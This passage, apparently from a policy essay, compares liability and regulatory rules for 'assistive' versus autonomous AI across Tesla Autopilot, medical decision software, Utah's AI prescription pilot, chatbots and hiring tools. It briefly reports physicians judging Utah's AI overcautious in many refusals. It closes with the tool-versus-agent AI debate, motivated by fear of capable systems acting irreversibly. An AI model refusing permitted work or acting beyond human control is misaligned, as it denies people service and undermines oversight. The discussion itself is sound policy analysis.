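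In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The attorneys general of those three states support Tesla, as does the Chamber, the largest American business federation. The plaintiffs said the car lacked limits on where Autopilot works, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that these features were not customary in 2019, that buyers did not expect them, and that extra braking could cause crashes when the car reacts to a threat that isn't there.

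The braking argument is the strongest of the three because nobody showed that another 2019 car would have stopped in time. The argument about where Autopilot works is weaker. One of Tesla's experts admitted that the company could have limited Autopilot to suitable roads, and General Motors already limited its system this way. Federal accident investigators had also recommended such limits to Tesla and five other carmakers after an earlier fatal crash.

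The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise advocacy group, challenges only the punitive award. It notes that a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages against Tesla on similar facts in 2025, and argues that the Constitution bars punitive damages from exceeding compensatory damages. If the Eleventh Circuit agreed only on the ratio, Tesla would still owe about $85 million.

Tesla won earlier trials over Autopilot, and Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported another settlement in September. Settlements leave few decisions for later courts to follow. A Florida state senator's bill to limit makers' liability died in committee in March 2026, though Electrek notes that he can reintroduce it.

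### California's case over two names

A licensing authority can act against a misleading product name even if no one has been hurt. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that the department had adopted an administrative judge's decision that marketing driver assistance as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading and broke state law. According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), Tesla replied that the department had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. The judge said the company was following a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

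The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The California DMV suspended neither license, permanently staying the manufacturing penalty and giving Tesla 60 days to correct its marketing. In February 2026 the DMV confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already added wording to "Full Self-Driving" to say that a driver must supervise.

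Tesla had benefited from both descriptions. In a 2016 commercial, it told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", while in court it relied on warnings that the same person had to stay in control. The California decision limits the first description, but it compensates nobody and leaves Level 2 drivers as responsible as before. Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports that a federal appeals court undid a certified class action over Tesla's self-driving claims, a setback for buyers seeking compensation for the marketing.

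### Immunity for the person in the seat

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a driver's legal responsibility depends on whether the government has authorized the car as self-driving. The government may do so only if the car can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. A company, called the authorized self-driving entity, must answer to regulators for how the car behaves. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives but keeps other duties, such as having insurance and being fit to take over.

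The car must clearly demand that the driver take control and give her enough time to do so. She keeps her immunity during that time, and if she doesn't respond, the car must handle the situation as safely as possible. This remedies a problem Elish found in American aviation rules, which held the pilot responsible for a badly managed handover.

A 2018 statute requires the insurer to compensate victims when an automated car causes a crash while driving itself. Victims do not have to prove a software defect first, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

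The 2024 Act also makes it an offense to market a car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself, unless it is authorized to do so. However, the Act would not have protected McGee. Autopilot needs supervision, so it could not have been authorized, and a person using a Level 2 system in Britain is still legally the driver. The government has aimed to have the whole scheme in force in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet ruled on a disputed handover under it.

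### The doctor's liability for following or rejecting advice

No comparable statute sets out when a doctor stops being responsible for a prescription. In the United States and England, a patient who sues a doctor for malpractice has to show that she fell below the standard of care, meaning roughly what competent colleagues would have done, and that this caused the harm. The program's advice does not replace that standard. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked through the combinations for American law. Applied to antibiotics, the main ones are these:

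| The program proposes | The doctor | Result for the patient | Is she likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong and unusual drug | Accepts | Harm | Yes |
| A wrong drug that is the usual choice | Accepts | Harm | No |
| The right drug, which is the usual choice | Rejects it | Harm | Yes |
| The right drug, which is unusual | Rejects it | Harm | No |
| The right drug, which is unusual | Accepts | Recovery | No, because there is no injury |

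In every row, the doctor is safe from liability if she follows usual practice, whatever the program proposes. In the last row, she can still face a claim, because the right drug can fail. Suppose the usual antibiotic cures 90 of 100 patients with an infection, and the program correctly proposes an unusual one that cures 95. If the doctor follows the program, five patients remain uncured, and each can argue that she departed from normal practice, whereas if she ignores it, ten remain uncured and none can make that argument. Price and colleagues concluded that the rules encourage doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes its benefit in cases where its advice is better.

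The standard may change if most hospitals adopt the program and it proves reliable, because rejecting its proposals could then become unusual. Courts may also give custom less weight. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, approved a restatement of malpractice law under which customary practice is strong evidence of reasonable care but not always a complete defense. Mock jurors seem to give custom less weight than the doctrine does, since doctors in the experiment by Tobia and colleagues gained little by rejecting unusual advice.

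In the allergy case, the doctor has a weak defense. Asking about allergies before prescribing is ordinary practice, so giving the drug without asking falls below the standard of care even if the program proposed it. Her defense is stronger if the patient was unconscious and the hospital's system did not show her the letter. Her lawyer would then argue that a competent colleague with the same two minutes and the same information on the screen would have prescribed the same drug.

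### Suing the vendor

The patient can also sue the software company for negligence or under product liability, which in its strict form requires a defect but no carelessness. American plaintiffs face several obstacles:

- **Software as a product.** Courts have disagreed on whether software is a product at all or a service or information, to which strict liability often does not apply.
- **Warnings to the doctor.** Under the learned intermediary rule, a maker of drugs or medical devices can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the physician. A line in the manual saying that the program does not read letters may be enough.
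- **Federal approval.** Since *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), devices that passed the FDA's strictest review are protected from most claims under state law. Most AI devices take an easier route that generally does not bring this protection.
- **Causation.** The vendor can say that the doctor made an independent decision.

The second and fourth obstacles both depend on the doctor's role. A company that sells its program as support for her judgment can warn her about risks and blame her for errors. If the program sent orders straight to the pharmacy, the company would have no doctor to warn or blame.

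Few cases about AI advice in medicine have been decided, so lawyers argue from cases about older software. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a surgeon used a hospital's ordering system to request continuous oxygen monitoring after an operation. The software recorded the order in a way that did not start monitoring right away, and the patient suffered brain damage. The maker blamed the users. In 2022 a federal appeals court reversed a ruling for the maker and let the defective design claim continue. The decision shows only that a user's mistake does not always end a case against the maker, much as in *Benavides*. The court did not find the software defective, and an ordering screen, unlike the AI systems in question, gives no advice about treatment.

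### When a company blames the machine

Companies can also try the opposite argument, that the system acted by itself. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. It told him he could travel first and claim the discount within 90 days. A page the chatbot linked to said the airline did not give refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

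Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy. He ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

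Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. The tribunal member saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the airline's website against another. A doctor would have a weaker excuse for not checking, because checking is part of her job. Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada also filed little evidence, so a better-prepared company might make a stronger case.

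California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defense that the AI caused it autonomously. If a program that recommends antibiotics starts proposing a dangerous drug after an update, neither the vendor nor the hospital can escape liability by saying that nobody chose that behavior.

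The statute preserves other defenses, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A vendor in California therefore can't argue that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but it can still argue that the doctor should have caught the error. This may make it more useful for defendants to describe their systems as augmenting human judgment, because they can no longer defend themselves by calling the systems autonomous.

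### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the EU market from December 9, 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, which removes the first obstacle that American patients face. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company also remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from things under its control, such as updates or the system's continued learning.

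The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

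The European rule that matters most to the argument about augmentation is that a company's liability to the injured person does not shrink because someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. If the program proposed a drug to an allergic patient and the doctor approved it without asking about allergies, the patient can recover full compensation from the vendor, which can then seek part of it from the doctor or the hospital under national law. In Florida, each party pays only its own share. A rule like Europe's would have let the *Benavides* plaintiffs claim the whole $129 million in compensation from Tesla instead of $42.6 million, though without the punitive damages. European courts usually award far less for such injuries.

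The label still matters a little, because judges decide what safety the public is entitled to expect partly from how the company presents the product. A vendor can therefore argue that nobody should expect a support tool to be right by itself. The directive's preamble limits this argument by stating that warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe. National governments must write these rules into their own law, which continues to govern the doctor's negligence. The European Commission has withdrawn a companion proposal that would have made it easier to sue the users of AI systems for fault.

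### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The usual economic argument, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), is that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost, because that party then has a reason to avoid it. The AMA's general principle on liability has the same basis.

Suppose 50 hospitals each use the antibiotic program for 73,000 prescriptions a year. Once in every 10,000 prescriptions, it misses an allergy recorded only in a letter, causing an average of $50,000 in harm. The expected harm is $5 per prescription. Having a doctor read the letters would take three extra minutes and cost $6 per prescription. The vendor could make the program read them for $1 million a year, or about 27 cents per prescription.

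If doctors and hospitals carry the liability, they have no financial reason to read the letters, since reading one costs $6 and saves $5. They pay for the injuries, patients continue to be harmed, and the vendor changes nothing. If the vendor carries the liability, it faces claims of about $18 million a year and spends the $1 million on the improvement. The hospitals could in principle pay for the improvement themselves, but each loses only $365,000 a year, so none would do it alone. Three of them together would if they knew they shared the problem, but a contract that forbids them to discuss flaws would keep them from finding out.

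By the same reasoning, the doctor should have some duties. Asking a conscious patient about allergies takes about ten seconds, which costs 33 cents at the same rate, and catches allergies that no letter mentions. If the vendor paid for every injury, the doctor would have less reason to ask. She should therefore remain liable for not asking, the vendor for the inputs it chose, and the hospital for a schedule that leaves no time to ask.

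By this standard, the division of fault in *Benavides* was sensible. McGee could have prevented the crash simply by looking up, and Tesla could have prevented many such crashes by locking drivers out after their fifth or tenth strikeout. The percentages are a jury's judgment, not a measurement, but a rule that put all the fault on the Level 2 driver would have given Tesla less reason to change its software.

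Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied the American military health system, in which active-duty patients could not sue over their treatment but their relatives could. Hospital spending was about 5% lower on patients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. The threat of lawsuits may therefore lead doctors to order more tests without making patients much safer. If so, making doctors more liable for a program's mistakes would do little for patients, especially in England, where the hospital pays anyway.

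Makers reply that liability will stop them from offering safety features. The Chamber calls the *Benavides* verdict an "innovation tax", because Tesla had added assistance that other cars lacked and then had to pay for not adding more. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, whose work both briefs cite, found with Michael Moore in 1993 that companies facing higher liability costs spent more on product development, but less when the costs were very high. That evidence is old and does not concern software. It gives the Eleventh Circuit a better reason to reduce the $200 million in punitive damages than to cancel the $42.6 million in compensation for Tesla's share of the harm.

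## Assistive software and exemptions from safety rules

Liability law usually matters after someone has been hurt, but safety rules apply earlier, when a company sells a product or an employer starts to use it. Many of these rules set fewer requirements for software that helps a person decide. Critics of the augmentation framing claim that this lets companies sell software that in practice makes the decision, without the checks meant for software that does so. Whether the claim holds for a particular rule depends on the rule's wording, who applies it first, and whether anyone later looks at how people use the product.

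### Four criteria for American medical software

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. The developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory test or monitoring device.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
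3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

All four criteria concern what the software is for. Developers apply the criteria themselves and do not have to tell the FDA that they consider a product exempt. The FDA does not review exempt products before sale, and their makers do not have the duties that device makers have afterwards, such as reporting deaths and serious injuries. The government can withdraw the exemption from a software function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but only after giving notice and taking comments.

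The FDA accepts nurses, pharmacists and other licensed professionals as reviewers of the software's recommendations, whereas the AMA wants a licensed physician. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients counts as a medical device.

### Leniency for a single recommendation

The FDA's January 2026 guidance explains how the agency interprets these criteria, but it does not bind courts or companies. Under the third criterion, exempt software may "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision but may not replace or direct the professional's judgment. Software can list and even rank treatment options and still meet this criterion, but a program that recommends one specific treatment, such as a single antibiotic, is legally a device.

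Under an exception it added in January, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic, as the hospital's does. The hospital's program can therefore reach patients without FDA review, although the AMA's billing taxonomy would class it as autonomous. That depends on agency policy, which a later administration could reverse without Congress.

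The antibiotic example is generous because doctors often have more than one reasonable drug to choose from, as the disagreements in the Lima survey suggested. A program that then shows only one drug takes a choice away from the doctor, and the exception doesn't cover it. The developer is the first to judge whether a second drug is appropriate, and it has a commercial reason to decide that none is.

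The FDA is stricter about urgent decisions. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease can qualify for the exception, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also counts as a device. This is because the FDA expects automation bias to increase when the user has too little time to consider other information. The agency now considers urgency mainly under the fourth criterion, since a professional in a hurry is unlikely to review the basis for a recommendation. A correction on January 29 removed leftover references to urgency from the discussion of the third criterion.

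The FDA's use of the evidence on automation bias is sensible, but the agency considers the task for which the developer designed the software, not how much time doctors actually have. In one of its examples of exempt software, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training". Such software stays exempt even on a ward that allows two minutes per patient. If the vendor's label restricts the antibiotic program to patients who are not urgently ill, and doctors use it for sepsis anyway, the program stays exempt unless other evidence, such as advertising, shows that the vendor meant it for sepsis.

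The fourth criterion still denies the exemption to some products that leave the choice to the doctor. The FDA describes a program that ranks treatments for depression from a database of clinical studies. Its users have time and training, and they can see which patient information it used. But it is still a device, because it does not give them the full studies, identify those that best match the patient, or show the warnings on the drugs' labels. The agency also recommends that software alert the professional when expected information is missing. That would help the patient whose allergy appears only in a referral letter, but only if the vendor had designed the program to check for letters.

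Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the update as incremental, while Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift, partly because the FDA withdrew separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the next day. The January 29 text still refers readers to a document of that name. The FDA presented the changes as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to Danzis and Dworkin's *What FDA Guidance Means For Future Of Health Software* (2026). Critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, also made a legal argument for loosening it, that the FDA had imposed conditions Congress never wrote (Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026)).

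### Utah's autonomous prescription renewals

Utah, by contrast, openly called a system autonomous when it agreed in January 2026 to let Doctronic, a health technology company, renew prescriptions with AI. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) promised the first AI to "legally prescribe routine refills". The same announcement also presented the system as assistive, quoting the senator who sponsored the underlying law as saying that the partnership ensured "automation supports, rather than replaces, human judgment".

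Utah's autonomous system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug. It covers about 190 common medicines for long-term use and excludes controlled substances, injections, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and short courses of antibiotics. The FDA tolerates unreviewed software that recommends an antibiotic to a doctor, but Utah's system may not handle that prescription.

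Utah planned the pilot in three phases. In the first, a licensed practitioner authorizes every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Doctronic will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began. "Right now it's still humans in the loop," Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said, "but the AI is still doing all the work."

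According to the company's figures for the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one physician found renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. Of every 100 requests, then, the first physician held up six or seven renewals the AI had recommended, and about two of those satisfied neither physician. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians thought it overcautious in 31% of those.

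The sample is small, the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and an independent review had only begun. But the reviewers held back about one in 11 recommendations, so they were not accepting everything. If the test is whether a reviewer would refuse a bad proposal, Utah's "autonomous" system left more of the decision with doctors than an "assistive" program whose users accept every proposal unread. That will change if the pilot moves to its next stage, because most renewals will then reach the pharmacy without anyone looking at them first.

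In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also compared a full medical record with the pharmacy dispensing history that Doctronic can use without one. A dispensing history does not reliably show laboratory results, new diagnoses or an allergic reaction after a single dose. The Office conceded that this information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. It still recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and note why patients decline.

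Part of its reasoning was that ordinary renewals are little better. Clinicians covering for a colleague often approve refills from a queue with limited review of each patient, and most states let pharmacists dispense emergency refills based on the dispensing history alone. This comparison weakens the case for a strict rule on AI. It also means the existing standard lets a licensed person approve prescriptions without making much of a decision.

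In the memorandum, the Office judged liability by what the system did. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the damages limit for renewals, because the company was in effect exercising clinical judgment. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and requiring questions about bleeding before each refill of certain blood thinners.

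Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter on April 20 asking the state to suspend the pilot, which the board had learned about only after the agreement. They argued that without contact with a physician, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Axios, 2026, *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*). The state replied the next day and kept the pilot running. By October, four companies had pilots and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The state has asked the board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

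Utah could waive only its own rules. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signaled it did not plan to intervene. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that Utah's system is a device under FDA guidance. So both Utah's system and the hospital's antibiotic program reach patients without FDA review. The company sends Utah monthly reports analyzing cases where doctors disagreed with its AI, but nobody has to send the FDA such reports about the antibiotic program.

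### The European Union's four exemptions

The European Union's AI Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Their makers must manage risks, test for accuracy, keep records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. One group of high-risk systems consists of uses listed in the Act, including hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Article 6(3) exempts a system in this group if it does one of four things:

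| Exemption | Example from the Act's preamble |
|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts incoming documents into categories |
| Improves the result of a human activity already completed | Polishes the language of a finished document |
| Detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Checks whether a teacher's grades depart from her usual pattern |
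| Prepares for an assessment | Translates or indexes files |

An exempt system must also pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Under the preamble, this means that the system does not influence the substance of a decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. An employer could not avoid the rules by having a manager sign a rejection that the software had in effect chosen. A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them, is always high-risk.

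The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also state that human involvement alone does not remove high-risk status. The guidelines are still a draft and are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended its consultation to July 23 and planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026.

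As in the United States, the developer classifies its own product. But it must write down its reasons and register an exempt system in a public EU database. National authorities can overrule the classification and fine a company that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the European Parliament and the member states kept it in simplified form, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

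None of the four exemptions would help the antibiotic program, because medical software becomes high-risk by another route. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside body's assessment before sale, and the AI Act treats products that need one as high-risk. The program falls under the European rules because it informs a doctor's decision, a role that helps it avoid review in the United States.

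The FDA treats a professional's ability to review a recommendation as a reason to drop other duties, while Article 14 of the EU AI Act adds human oversight to the other duties on high-risk systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard it, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias, though awareness doesn't guarantee that they will resist the bias. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If human review catches few errors in practice, as much of the evidence suggests, the European rules still require testing and record-keeping.

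However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties in July. They will apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028. Until then, European doctors and job applicants rely on older law.

The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component", a category of parts in regulated products that can be high-risk. AI functions that only assist users or improve performance will not automatically count as safety components, provided that their failure would not endanger health or safety. Calling a function "driver assistance" therefore does not exclude it if a malfunction could cause a crash.

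### When a person's decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. The organization must then generally let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 22 does not apply if a human makes the decision, and the organization makes the initial judgment about whether one did.

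The word "solely" seems to let organizations avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on automated decisions. Green found the same weakness in other policies on government algorithms. European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in their guidelines on the article, adopted before the GDPR took effect. Under the guidelines, an organization cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and someone who routinely applies an automated result without any influence on it does not count as human involvement. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal followed similar reasoning in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

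The Court of Justice's December 2023 decision in the SCHUFA case went further. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked the agency to explain her score. It told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that the lender, not the agency, had made the decision.

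The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges were also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because the customer would have to ask the lender for an explanation and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

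On this reasoning, the maker of a tool can be responsible for an automated decision even if its customer has a person make the final one. A hospital in Germany whose doctors accepted every proposal from an antibiotic program would arguably be making automated decisions about its patients. But someone has to show how strongly the user relies on the tool. The German court knew what banks did with low scores, whereas a patient would need the hospital's records of when doctors overrode the program.

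### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software used to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The law's wording would cover many assistive tools, but the city agency that enforces it defined the quoted phrase narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies solely on its score, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgment.

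The law applies if an employer gives 34% of the weight to a score and 33% each to experience and an interview. It doesn't apply if all three have equal weight, even though the score then affects nearly as many decisions. An employer can make this change in a spreadsheet, and nobody outside the company can see the weights.

In *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators acting as job seekers checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because they may use no such software or may have decided that theirs falls outside the law's definition. The paper calls this result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether a missing report or notice is lawful.

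The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025. The city agency responsible had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When auditors called the city's information line with test complaints about hiring software, operators misdirected most of the calls. Much of the failure was therefore due to weak enforcement, which a better definition would not have fixed. But the definition added to the failure by letting employers decide privately that the law did not apply to them.

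### California and Colorado

California narrowed its rules on decision-making technology before adopting them. In late 2024 the state's privacy agency proposed rules for technology that replaces human decisions or "substantially facilitates" them, for example by supplying a key factor in a person's decision. Businesses objected that this would cover ordinary software. The final rules, which the state approved in September 2025, cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or health care, must comply by January 2027. They must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request, and in many cases let people opt out.

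The agency counted a person as involved only if they knew how to interpret the output, reviewed it together with other relevant information, and had the authority to change the decision. A doctor needs similar competence, information and authority for her approval to be a real decision. The agency's test does not cover time, except as far as a real review requires it, or whether the person ever disagrees with the machine. A business that adds a conscientious reviewer is legitimately exempt from the duties. A business whose reviewer is careless should still have to meet them, but it makes the first assessment of whether it is exempt, and the applicant has not received the notice that might have led her to question that assessment.

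Colorado has reduced companies' duties under its AI law more than it has narrowed the law's scope. The 2024 law covered systems that make an important decision about a person or are a "substantial factor" in one, expressly including systems whose output assists in the decision and could alter it. It required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination and assess their systems' impact. Legislators delayed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 189, which takes effect in January 2027. The new law still applies when automated technology materially influences a decision, even if a person makes it. It drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, but still requires companies to give notice, explain unfavorable decisions, and let people correct their data and ask for human review.

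Colorado and California both reduced the burden on business, but someone turned down for a job in Colorado will still learn that software influenced the result. In California, a rejected applicant may not learn this if a recruiter reviewed the software's score.

### One recruiter under five rules

A recruiter with 300 applications might use software that scores each one. She could read only the 20 files with the highest scores, or she could read all 300 and give the score the same weight as experience and education.

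| Rule | Reads only the top 20 | Reads all 300, score has equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covers the 280 she never reads | Depends on how strongly she draws on the score |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk | High-risk, because the software profiles applicants |
| New York City | Covered | Not covered |
| California, from January 2027 | Covered | Not covered if she understands the score, weighs the other information and can overrule it |
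| Colorado, from January 2027 | Covered | Probably covered if the score affects who gets the job |

All five rules cover the first case, so a human signature alone doesn't always avoid them. They differ in the second case. New York's rule depends on the weight the employer assigns to the score, which may differ from the score's actual influence on the recruiter. If she sees the score before she reads the file, it may affect how she judges everything in it. California's rule depends on what she does, while the GDPR and Colorado's rule depend on whether the software changed the result. The AI Act considers both the software's purpose and its influence, but allows no exemption for profiling.

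The FDA's test relies the most on a product's label, although the label has to match the product's design. This supports the critics' premise that classification depends more on stated purpose than on use. The European rules contradict that premise, at least on paper. New York's record also shows that a rule that mentions influence can still fail if only the company that would bear the duties can observe that influence.

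Rules based on actual influence are hard to apply before a product is sold. A vendor that sells the antibiotic program to 50 hospitals can't know in advance which of them will give doctors time to disagree. After *SCHUFA*, a company's legal position can depend on how its customers behave. Developers can apply a test of purpose in advance, and a regulator can inspect the design without visiting a hospital. A workable compromise is to classify the product by its purpose before the sale and revise the classification when evidence of use arrives, which requires someone to collect that evidence.

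### The case for exemptions

Much exempt software carries little risk and can prevent harm. The FDA's list of exempt software includes vaccination reminders, warnings about duplicate tests, and alerts when a doctor prescribes a drug to which the patient is allergic. In the earlier example of 50 hospitals, allergies recorded only in letters led to 365 injuries a year. If a simple alert based on those letters prevented half of these injuries, each year of regulatory delay would lead to about 180 injuries that the alert could have prevented. Review before sale would be worth the delay only if it prevented more harm than the delay caused.

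Compliance also costs money, and small companies can least afford it. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI largely because the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready. A rule that developers cannot yet follow may keep a useful tool off the market without making patients safer.

The most interesting defense is that a conditional exemption changes what companies build. National Law Review's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026) advises developers to rely on ordinary clinical information, offer options instead of commands, and explain the reasoning clearly enough for a clinician to evaluate. A vendor that follows this advice would replace a design like the accept button with one closer to the Dutch bar chart. The maker of the FDA's hypothetical depression program could earn the exemption by adding the studies and the warnings,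 which would help doctors whatever the company's motive. The FDA has weakened this incentive by tolerating single recommendations, since a vendor can now keep the accept button if it judges that only one drug is appropriate. The incentive also depends on vendors expecting someone to check, and it only rewards them for making a review possible, which a doctor may still skip.

Nobody knows how often the exemption for American medical software covers a product that in practice makes the clinical decision. Exempt developers do not register their products or report injuries to the FDA, so researchers have no list to sample from. Congress could keep the exemption but require developers to register exempt products with a short statement of reasons, as the EU does. It could also ask companies whose software recommends treatments to publish how often clinicians reject the recommendations, much as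 Utah has Doctronic report disagreements. The FDA could at least use low rejection rates to choose which hospitals to visit first.

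## Tools, agents and the rules for the most capable AI

The FDA's exemption favors software that shows a professional her options and leaves the choice to her. Some AI researchers want far more powerful systems to work only this way. They fear that a system more capable than its users could do irreversible harm if it acted on its own, so they propose building AI that gives advice and leaves any action to people.

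### The case for tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known early case for distinguishing AI tools from AI agents. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he objected that the institute, a research group worried about the dangers of advanced AI, neglected this difference.

*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions. Both kinds of system use data to calculate which action would maximize some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains the calculation in a form people can use, including the action's probable results and which other actions would also do well. His example of a tool, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but leaves the driving to him.

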